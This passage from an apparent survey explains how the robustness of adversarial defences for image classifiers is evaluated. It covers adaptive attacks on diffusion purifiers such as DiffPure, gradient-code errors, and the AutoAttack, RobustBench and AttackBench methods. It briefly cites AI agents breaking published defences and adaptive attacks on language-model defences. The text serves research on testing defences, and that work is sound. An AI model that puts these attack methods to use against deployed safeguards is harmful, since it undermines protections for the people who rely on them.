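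Later that year, the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores. The newer model Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and several agents combined broke 37%. On the course exercises, the figures were 79% and 87%. Much stronger agents have appeared since mid-2025, when these scores were obtained, so the scores are best read as a minimum. These results already qualify Tramèr and colleagues' statement that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The statement still holds for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but an agent can read each defence's code and write a new attack for it.

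### How much a re-test proves

Re-testers choose their targets, and could choose defences that look weak. The ICLR 2018 study largely avoids this problem because it covered every defence that met its conditions. Tramèr and colleagues selected papers from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported on every one they selected. They included some defences because these looked doubtful, such as k-winners-take-all, which is designed to mask its gradients. They included others because these looked strong, such as asymmetrical adversarial training, where the work seemed free of mistakes.

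Even so, thirteen failures out of thirteen do not mean that every defence fails. If the thirteen had been a random sample, the result would still be compatible with about one defence in five withstanding such attacks. The sample also left out most work on adversarial training, the family with the best record. Failed attempts to break a defence are probably published less often, since researchers rarely regard even a successful break of one defence as a contribution in itself. The pattern does extend beyond images, however. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks against four of five language-model defences that had stopped nearly all of the fixed ones.

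The result also depends on who runs the re-test. Xiao and colleagues, who invented k-winners-take-all, reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained network. Croce and Hein reduced this to 8.0%, and Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each picture. The comparison between AI agents is cleaner because they all faced the same defences. They broke between about 6% and 30% of them, depending on which model ran the agent. Comparing two defences is therefore risky if one has received more attention than the other.

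Re-tests also have no agreed stopping point. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as applying known techniques until the defence breaks or the tester runs out of attempts. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% and 37% accuracy for the two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training. They explained that the defence and their attack were both simple, the defence's gradients were interpretable, and doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These are sensible reasons, but interpretable gradients are now much weaker evidence because *Ensemble everything everywhere* had them too. No fixed list of attacks can serve as a stopping rule, because for any attack it is possible to build a weak defence that blocks it.

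Athalye and colleagues defend trying attacks until one succeeds. They argue that an attacker needs only one method that works, because a defender has to show that none does. Repeating an experiment until the result comes out as hoped would usually be a serious flaw, but here the number of failed attempts makes no difference, because anyone can check the images that the successful attack produced. An attack refutes a claim of 57% accuracy if the classifier gets more than 43% of the test images wrong, including those it misclassifies without any attack.

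This reply holds only if the images are valid. They must stay within the budget, which the images in the first re-test of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence exceeded, and a person must still see the original class. They must also fool the defence that the inventors proposed. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defences had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote, and their version of PixelDefend used a newer generative model than the original. Confirmation from the inventors helps. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or images to the inventors of all thirteen defences, and twelve replied and accepted the results.

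Without a proof, attacks cannot confirm that a defence is robust, but surviving repeated attacks is still evidence. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under attack on their CIFAR-10 network in 2017. Athalye and colleagues got 47% for the same method a year later, and AutoAttack got 44.04% in 2020. Many of the people who broke the other defences also attacked this one, with the same tools and every incentive to succeed, and the measured accuracy has changed little.

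## Tests that attack the purifier and the classifier together

A purifier is harder to re-test than an adversarially trained network, because an attack has to account for everything the purifier does to the image before the classifier sees it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a purifier called DiffPure and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. In 2023, two other groups each measured about 47% for the same defence.

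### Add noise, remove it, classify

PixelDefend and other early purifiers used older generative models. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. It treats every image the same way, attacked or not:

1. Mix the image x with random noise n, giving √a · x + √(1 − a) · n. The constant a lies between 0 and 1, and the defender sets it by choosing a noise level t*. A higher t* means a smaller a and more noise.
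2. Remove the noise in many small steps. In each step the network estimates the noise in the current picture and subtracts part of it, then the purifier adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, trained without adversarial examples.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1, which makes a about 0.90 and gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this is about 40 colour steps, five times the attacker's limit of eight. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, and denoising is meant to bring back a natural picture of the same class.

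Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean images. The proof covers whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular image correctly again. Noise also destroys detail that the classifier needs. As t* rises, clean accuracy falls steadily, while accuracy under attack first rises and then falls.

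### Why the gradient is hard to compute

At t* = 0.1, DiffPure removes the noise in 100 steps, each a pass through a deep network. To compute the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to backpropagate through all of them, which normally means keeping every step's intermediate results in memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

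The noise also differs on every run, so the attacker has to average many gradients (EOT), each of which is slow to compute. Lee and Kim estimate that one test with 200 attack steps, 20 gradients per step and 30 passes through the diffusion network would take almost ten days on a single A100 graphics card. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier weakened to nine steps and still managed only 16 images a day per card. It also reports that the randomness alone sometimes makes such a defence misclassify an image it would otherwise get right.

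BPDA avoids the long computation by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is poor for diffusion purifiers because they substantially change even clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression barely alter them. In Nie and colleagues' own tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA, about 11 points higher than under AutoAttack.

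The AutoAttack test used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. Solving a second equation in the opposite direction gives the gradient without storing the intermediate steps. The gradient is exact if the computer solves both equations exactly, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

### How DiffPure's score fell

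Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortened copy of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in 20 larger steps instead of 100. They computed ordinary gradients through the copy, then gave the finished images to the real 100-step defence. They also tried PGD in place of AutoAttack. DiffPure's accuracy (%) in the four combinations was as follows:

| Source of the gradients | AutoAttack | PGD |
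|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64 | 74.38 |
| Shortened purifier | 63.60 | 46.84 |

The first figure comes from Nie and colleagues, and the other three come from Lee and Kim. All four were measured with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, 512 test images and 20 averaged gradients per step.

Accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.84% only when better gradients were combined with a switch from AutoAttack to PGD. With adjoint gradients, PGD was slightly weaker than AutoAttack. Better gradients lowered accuracy by seven points under AutoAttack and by more than 27 points under PGD. PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, so part of PGD's advantage may come from the longer search.

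With 512 images and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, far too small to explain a drop of 24. (Lee and Kim give a spread of ±1.44 points, but that is the variation between five runs on the same images and leaves out the luck of which images they drew.)

Lee and Kim recommend using full gradients where memory allows and gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier where it doesn't. The 46.84% accuracy came from a shortened copy, so it is still an approximation. Closer copies gave stronger attacks, with accuracy falling from 62.93% with a 4-step copy to 50.12% with 10 steps and 46.84% with 20. Exact gradients might well have lowered it further, although Lee and Kim found that at a higher noise level, extra steps in the copy sometimes weakened the attack.

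Their cleanest comparison uses a variant of DiffPure that removes noise deterministically in ten steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. Under the same PGD attack, the variant's accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. Nie and colleagues had measured 39.86% for a similar variant under AutoAttack, so the size of the adjoint method's error probably depends on the solver's settings.

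The new test also changed how purification compares with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 66.01% under PGD, well above DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences was better than using either alone. But Lee and Kim found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of one adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

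### Exact gradients and an extra loss

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) showed how to fit the whole 100-step computation into memory. The attack saves only the image after each step. It then works backwards, rebuilding one step at a time, computing that step's gradient and discarding the step's other values. Memory use stays almost constant even for 1,000 steps, but each step has to be calculated twice.

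The attack also adds a second term to the loss. At several stages of denoising, this term pushes the partly denoised image away from the equally noisy image from the stage when noise was being added. It provides a gradient in the middle of the computation, where the gradient from the classifier may have become too small or unstable.

DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% with the same classifier, budget and noise level. Kang and colleagues report using 512 images and averaging over three random seeds. But all fifteen DiffAttack scores in their main comparisons are whole multiples of 1/128, which would be unlikely unless the sample was smaller. With 128 images, the standard error would be about 4.4 points. Lee and Kim's attack also used different gradients and a different loss, so its nearly identical result of 46.84% is partly luck. Both results still support the conclusion that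 70.64% was much too high.

DiffPure had also passed one of the usual checks for gradient masking, which is that a black-box attack should be weaker than a white-box attack. In Kang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 82.81% under Square Attack, a black-box attack, and lower under the white-box attack that used adjoint gradients. That white-box attack still missed adversarial examples for about a quarter of the test images.

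Kang and colleagues changed the gradients and the loss together, so their main comparison can't separate the two effects. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) conclude that the extra loss makes the attack weaker and that a standard attack with correct gradients does better.

### Errors in the gradient code

Kassis and colleagues inspected the code of earlier attacks and found faults even in versions meant to compute exact gradients. Some are small numerical errors. For example, a widely used software library rounds the time values in the denoising process, so an attack that rebuilds the steps can call the network at slightly different times on the backward pass. Other attacks averaged too few gradients because they ran the purifications one after another. Kassis and colleagues run them in parallel and average up to 128 gradients.

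A more serious fault is that earlier code ignored guidance when computing gradients. Guided purifiers pull the picture towards the original input during denoising to preserve its content, so the attacker's change influences the result through both the noisy starting picture and the guidance. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so the code left out the only route by which an attack could affect their results.

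Lee and Kim's results for a guided purifier called GDMP show how much a poor gradient can hide. They tested it without guidance and with two kinds, one based on squared pixel differences and one on SSIM (accuracy in %, at 8/255):

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD through a shortened purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Squared differences | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

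Under PGD, SSIM guidance is by far the least robust of the three versions, probably because guidance pulls the picture back towards the attacker's version. Under BPDA alone, the three look equally robust, and SSIM guidance would seem the best choice because it has the highest clean accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues also challenge the theory behind these defences, which assumes that denoising always leads back to a natural picture. The denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attacker can choose an input that makes it estimate the noise wrongly. They prove that an attack using gradients through the whole system steers the denoising process towards pictures the classifier mislabels. The theorem describes what the attack optimises, but experiments are still needed to measure how often it succeeds within a given budget.

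### One run, a majority vote or the worst of several

The score of a randomised defence also depends on how many times the evaluator runs it on each finished image. Suppose the defence misclassifies a certain adversarial image with probability q on each run. An evaluator could run it once, take a majority vote over 11 runs, or count the image as correct only if all 11 runs are right. The chance that the image counts as correct is then:

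| q | Single run | Majority of 11 | Worst of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 92% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 25% | Under 0.01% |

Nie and colleagues, like most others who tested these purifiers, purified each finished image once. Kassis and colleagues call this statistically invalid, which seems too strong for accuracy averaged over a whole test set. Random variation between runs largely cancels out, so the average is a fair estimate of how often a single submission is classified correctly. But one run is a poor measure of how reliably any particular image is classified, and the average assumes that the attacker gets only one try.

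Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker may be able to submit the same image more than once. They typically run ten purifications, by analogy with a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts, and count the attack as successful if any of them leads to an error. Kassis and colleagues note that someone trying to get past a spam filter can often retry without limit. With corrected gradients and this kind of scoring, they report robustness below 17.19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46.84%, because the newer test both improves the attack and gives the attacker more chances. A fair comparison also requires scoring clean images the same way, since repeated runs catch errors that occur by chance without any attack.

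Kassis and colleagues suggest majority voting as a better way to deploy a purifier, and found that it gave partial protection against norm-bounded attacks. Voting helps on images that most runs classify correctly and hurts on the others, so its effect on accuracy under attack depends on how far the attack has raised q. In Lee and Kim's tests with twice DiffPure's usual t*, averaging 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points but left accuracy under attack about the same.

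They then reduced the voting version's accuracy to about 0% with an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, in smooth patterns that noise doesn't easily obscure. This attack limits changes to the image by a perceptual measure rather than an ℓ∞ budget, so the result doesn't show that robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero.

### Purifiers that optimise each image

Diffusion purifiers are adaptive test-time defences, which adjust the input or the model while classifying each image. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues published recommendations for testing these defences, and Lee and Kim's advice largely follows them. Two of Lee and Kim's other re-tests show why the advice is needed. DISCO, which re-estimates the colour of every pixel, scored 47.18% under BPDA and 0% with full gradients. SODEF, which moves the network's internal features towards stable points, appeared to raise a classifier's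 accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients. With ordinary gradients the accuracy was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

Some of these defences run a small optimisation of their own. Starting from the input z₀, they repeatedly move the picture in a direction that lowers some measure G of how unnatural it is:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η ∇G(zₖ)

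An attacker needs to know how a change in the input affects the final picture. By the chain rule, each step multiplies a small change by

I − η ∇²G(zₖ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is, and ∇²G contains the second derivatives of G. If the attack code treats ∇G as a fixed number, the second term disappears and every step seems to pass changes on untouched. The purifier still cleans the picture, but the attack can't take the cleaning into account.

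Suppose each step halves any change to one pixel but removes only 1% of a change to another. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the first change and 90% of the second remain. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget should therefore put nearly all of it into the second pixel. The faulty gradient makes both changes seem to survive the purifier equally well, so the attacker may use most of the budget on the first pixel, where it has little effect.

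In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) explain that this mistake is easy to make because PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, leaves out second derivatives unless the programmer asks for them. They found the mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier for CLIP, and repeated the CIFAR-10 test under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the derivatives restored. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for one version of CLIPure and from 88.0% to 0.0% for the other. Averaging gradients over the randomness would not have exposed the problem, because every gradient in the average ignores the purifier's response.

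### Defences that report surviving stronger tests

Wesego and Rooshenas also propose their own defence that optimises each image, called TARO. It adds noise to the image at two or three levels, denoises each version, and moves the image towards a combination of the results. Its main result is 88.27% at 8/255 for the two-level version, compared with 0% for the classifier alone. But the attack in that test used 20 steps and a one-step approximation of the gradient through TARO's loop, so the test doesn't meet the standard they applied to CLIPure.

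They also ran AutoAttack through the complete loop on 128 images. The two-level version scored 71.09%, about 17 points and more than four standard errors below its score in the main test. A version that adds a second network, trained on adversarial changes, scored 87.50%, which would put it 12 points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

Such a large advance warrants caution, because the standard error is about three points and the inventors used their own attack. They also changed some of the defence's settings to suit the attack. For example, the second network's version takes optimisation steps of size 0.1 in the PGD test and 0.02 in the BPDA test, but a real defender has to choose a step size before knowing which attack is coming. Under BPDA, the accuracy of a three-level version with the second network fell only from 93.59% to 93.04%, which suggests that the attack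 hardly worked.

However, TARO withstood the smooth-pattern attack designed to break diffusion purifiers. In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests on 64 images, DiffPure scored 0.0% and the two-level version with the second network scored 90.10%.

*ADBM* (2024) proposes a different diffusion model for purification. It argues that earlier tests of DiffPure were too weak, and uses PGD with full gradients, many steps and many averaged samples. Wesego and Rooshenas list ADBM at 70.51% under BPDA, more than ten points below DiffPure, but BPDA is a poor attack on both, so this ranking is weak evidence of which defence is more robust.

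Defenders can also argue that randomness is a real protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that most of these defences' resistance comes from randomness rather than from removing the attacker's change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response to an image.

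Randomness can raise a defence's score by making the gradient noisy, which an attacker can overcome by averaging more samples. It can also mean that no single change to the input fools the classifier on most runs. If a defence chose at random among three equally likely versions, each with a different weak point, and no change could exploit more than one, even a perfect attacker would succeed only a third of the time.

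Nie and colleagues' results suggested a large benefit from randomness, with the random version of DiffPure scoring 70.64% and the deterministic version 39.86%. Lee and Kim found a much smaller benefit when they used a stronger attack. They compared a purifier that adds fresh noise at every denoising step with one that adds noise only at the start. At DiffPure's usual noise level, the first scored 44.77% and the second 37.15%. With twice as many noising steps, they scored 50.43% and 51.29%, a difference well within the sampling error.

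## Fixed attack suites applied to many defences

Most defences never get a custom re-test. The practical substitute is a fixed attack suite, which runs the same attacks with the same settings on every defence. The best-known suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020 from four attacks described earlier:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy: one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss: nine targeted runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
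3. FAB: nine targeted runs of 100 steps.
4. Square Attack: one run of 5,000 trials.

The user chooses the norm and ε, and every other setting is fixed. The attacks run in this order, each only on the images on which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. On CIFAR-10 the targeted runs cover every wrong class, but on ImageNet they cover only nine of the 999. Croce and Hein accepted this limit for FAB because its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much memory when there are hundreds of classes.

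### The first large test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for all but one network. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The published figure for the remaining network came from 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of it.

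These drops changed the ranking of the defences. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the one with the highest published accuracy under attack fell from 68.7% to 36.45% under AutoAttack. That put it in 17th place, well below the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%. A network adversarially trained with extra data ranked first, at 59.53%.

Some papers had tested only a subset of the images, so small differences from the published figures mean little. The 49 networks are also not a random sample, because some researchers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model, but neither problem could explain drops of 30 points.

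The individual attacks were much less reliable than the suite:

| Attack | Networks on which it beat the published figure | Largest shortfall against the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Auto-PGD with DLR is the only one of the four attacks that never failed badly. Each of the others missed most of the adversarial examples on at least one network, but another attack in the suite then found them. Square Attack beat the published figure on all nine MNIST networks and was usually the strongest of the four there, although it looks weak in the table.

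Croce and Hein adapted the suite to randomised defences as described earlier. In all nine tests of such defences, accuracy was below the published figure, and in seven the gap was more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench turns this protocol into a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves and require a public paper and a copy of the trained network. They may temporarily list a network without having a copy, but mark its score as unverified. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

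The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence. The first is networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks fail on these, and the usual remedy, BPDA, needs a stand-in chosen for each defence. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients. The second is randomised networks. Averaging gradients is sometimes not enough to attack them, and they can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. The third is networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. Their gradients take a great deal of computation or are impractical to compute, and testing them usually requires a hand-made loss.

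Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred to leave out some defences rather than publish doubtful scores, and promised to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appeared. Until then, the leaderboard can't show whether a randomised purifier is better than adversarial training.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a network that meets the rules, so the software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The warning automates the check that black-box attacks do not beat white-box ones. Croce and colleagues added it because of Xiao and colleagues' network, on which running Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, still far above the 0.16% reached by a custom attack.

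The leading scores have risen a good deal since 2020. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 count of the leaderboard had 75.28% accuracy under attack, about 16 points more than the leader in Croce and Hein's first test. Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured the top-ranked networks on two harder datasets, at 42.7% on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 and 58.3% on ImageNet with 4/255. These two figures are probably about half a point too high, because Wang used a shortened suite. Wang's list also has a different CIFAR-10 leader, measured at 74.1%, so it probably predates the 75.28% entry. Training that network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

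### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best known

AutoAttack's score does not show how much lower a better attack could push it. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure this gap for individual attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. AttackBench records the smallest successful change found during the run, whereas many attack programs return only the last one.

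For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any of the attacks found. These distances give the curve that a combination of all the attacks would produce. The optimality index measures how close a single attack's curve comes to it:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. A is the area under the single attack's accuracy curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined attacks. An attack that matches the combined attacks on every image scores 100%, and one that fails on every image within ε₀ scores 0%. Cinà and colleagues average the index over several networks so that an attack cannot rank highly by working well on only one.

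Suppose a network classifies five clean images correctly, and the combined attacks fool it on these images at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. Then ε₀ is 0.08, and A* is the average distance, 0.048. Another attack needs distances of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.08 on the same images. Its fourth distance counts as 0.08 because the area stops at ε₀, so A is 0.052. Its optimality is (0.08 − 0.052) / (0.08 − 0.048), or 87.5%. At a budget of 0.05, it succeeds on the same two images as the combination, but at 0.025 it leaves accuracy at 80%, compared with 60% for the combination.

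An attack can have a high index and still make sizeable errors at small budgets. The most robust image sets ε₀, so a single very robust image can raise every attack's score. If the fifth image in the example needed a change of 0.20 under both, the attack would score 95% despite making the same errors on the other images. The index also compares attacks only with each other, so an adversarial example that they all miss has no effect on it.

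On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, the highest in that group, and FGSM scored 62.9%. FGSM's score looks fairly good for a one-step attack, partly because the evaluators repeated it with different budgets and partly because the scale tends to give high scores. Most of the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its length does not determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100% on average, so combining attacks still helps.

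### Choosing a suite under a query limit

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the optimality index to build new suites. They collected 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images for each. The pool includes a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε for each image as it runs. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the networks to choose the attacks, as follows:

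1. Start with an empty suite.
2. For every attack in the pool, calculate how much the average index would rise if the attack had more passes, and divide the gain by the number of extra passes.
3. Give extra passes to the attack with the largest gain per pass.
4. Repeat until the suite reaches its limit or no addition helps.

They built suites with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The larger suites extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if the result is unclear. In ℓ∞, the procedure assigned 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes to versions of Auto-PGD, which already accounts for two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

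The other 13 networks were used to test whether the suites work on defences that were not used to choose them. The table compares the largest suite with AutoAttack on these networks. The last column uses the standard budget for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average index | New suite's average index | Networks on which the new suite's index is at least as high | New suite's average accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
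|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack was already close to the best known result, with an index between about 94% and 100% for all 30 networks in all three norms. For a network with a clean accuracy of 90% whose combined curve averages 30% between 0 and ε₀, each missing point of the index corresponds to an average overestimate of 0.6 points in accuracy, so an index of 94% means an error of almost four points. The ℓ2 results include an error of about that size on an ImageNet network where AutoAttack's index was 93.7%. AutoAttack left accuracy at 20.3% at the standard budget, while the new suite lowered it to 15.5%.

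For ℓ∞ at the standard budget, the setting that most papers report, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, and the new suites matched or beat it on only five of the 13 networks. That comparison favours AutoAttack, because Scionis and colleagues chose their attacks for the whole curve. The comparison of curves favours the new suites. AutoAttack gives accuracy at one ε, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which adds some error to AutoAttack's index.

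AutoAttack also often needed less computation. It stops attacking an image after the first success, so its average in ℓ∞ ranged from about 200 passes per image on the weakest of the 13 networks to about 6,700 on the most robust. However, those passes measure accuracy at only one perturbation budget, while 12,000 passes of the new suite give the entire curve of accuracy against budget.

These results apply mainly to ordinary adversarially trained networks. Scionis and colleagues point out that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it can't properly test defences with masked gradients or steps that have no derivative. A high index for AutoAttack on these 30 networks doesn't show that it is reliable against a defence like *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 11.3% under a custom attack.

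### Trimmed suites

A standard suite takes a lot of computation on large networks, so some researchers shorten it. Wang left FAB out of AutoAttack, used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, and reduced the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, leaving out FAB probably makes little difference to the result. In Croce and Hein's first test, the other three attacks added almost nothing to Auto-PGD with DLR on Mądry and colleagues' network. But FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on some less conventional defences, so an evaluator can safely drop it only if they already know what kind of network they are testing.

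The sampling error from using fewer images is larger than the half-point bias. With 2,500 test images and an accuracy near 74%, the standard error is about 0.9 points. Wang tests each defence on the same images as the network it builds on, which cancels some of this error when the two are compared, but scores from the trimmed suite are still too imprecise to rank two leaderboard entries half a point apart.

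Wang argues that cutting the attack to 40 steps does not affect comparisons because every network gets the same test. That holds only if the cut weakens the attack equally against all of them. A defence that slows the attack without removing the adversarial examples benefits more from the shorter run, as the ensemble-diversity defence did when its inventors stopped PGD after ten steps.

Wang's own defence replaces the last layer of an adversarially trained network with a rule that picks the class whose typical features are nearest to the image's. These typical features depend partly on the network's predictions for the other images in the same batch. A tiny change to an image can flip one of these predictions and make the features jump, so the gradient is unreliable for finding attacks. Wang therefore ran Auto-PGD on the original network and on a smoothed version of the defence, then tested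 the resulting images on the real defence. Wang also ran Square Attack on the real defence.

Under this test, the defence raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. The gradient attacks were fully white-box on the original network but only approximate on the defended one, so the results can't show whether the 2.3-point gain comes from a real improvement or from the weaker attack.

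### The case for and against a fixed test

The main argument for a fixed suite is that it makes scores comparable. Two defences tested with custom attacks may have faced very different amounts of effort, whereas AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every defence and needs no expertise to run. Running it before publication would also have exposed most of the inflated scores in Croce and Hein's sample.

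The main argument against a fixed suite is that designers know the test in advance and can tune a defence to it without meaning to, by keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose a team tries 20 equally robust versions, and the amount by which AutoAttack overestimates their robustness varies with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-scoring version will look 1.9 points more robust than a typical one. Repeated over many teams and years, this selection favours defences on which the suite happens to be weak.

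Croce and colleagues anticipated the problem and tried to limit it with their exclusions, warning and request for outside attacks. They also describe the same problem with attacks. Researchers often test new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network, where the best two attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points, so some attacks may have become specialised to that network. RobustBench offers more than 80 trained networks for download, partly so that researchers can test new attacks on a wider range.

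The suite also cannot adapt to an unusual defence, a limitation that is easier to demonstrate than tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* builds a network from simulated oscillators that start in random states. This randomness makes the network ineligible for RobustBench, so the paper uses AutoAttack's randomised version with 20 gradients per step. It reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. This is higher than the best score in Bunzel's count of the leaderboard, but the paper treats RobustBench's scores only as context because the tests differ.

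The paper compares the oscillator network directly with its main rival, DiffPure, which it lists at 71.29% under the same randomised suite. But Lee and Kim lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% using PGD with better gradients, so the suite had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 20 points. The oscillator network's score of 76.63% therefore needs to be checked with an attack designed around the oscillators. This doesn't show that the network is weak, and the paper also reports results for black-box attacks, transferred images and longer PGD runs.

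Low accuracy under AutoAttack refutes a claim of robustness, whatever the defence. High accuracy is good evidence of robustness for a deterministic, adversarially trained network, because stronger searches have found few additional adversarial examples on such networks. For defences that use randomness, abrupt jumps or heavy preprocessing, high accuracy does not establish robustness, and a custom attack is still needed.

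### Curves and rankings without a fixed ε

A single budget can also give a misleading ranking. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the networks at each. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places across the budgets, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. They found only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget, so much of the ℓ∞ movement seems to happen below it, where clean accuracy still largely decides the order.

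One of the ℓ2 crossings is between two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against ℓ∞ changes and the other against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first network has 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and the second has 58.9%, but at larger budgets the second is more accurate. Someone who expects changes larger than 0.5 would therefore choose differently from someone who reads only the leaderboard.

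To rank networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the defence optimality index:

defence optimality = area under the network's curve / area under the best curve

The best curve describes a hypothetical network that fails on each image at the same distance as whichever real network is most robust on that image. On this index, the two networks just described score 59.5% and 60.4%, so the one that trailed by 12 points at one budget now leads by 0.9 points.

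The index also shows that robustness in one norm poorly predicts robustness in another. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first in ℓ∞, with 87.7%, ranks 16th of 20 in ℓ2. A network trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranks first in ℓ1, third in both ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th in ℓ∞.

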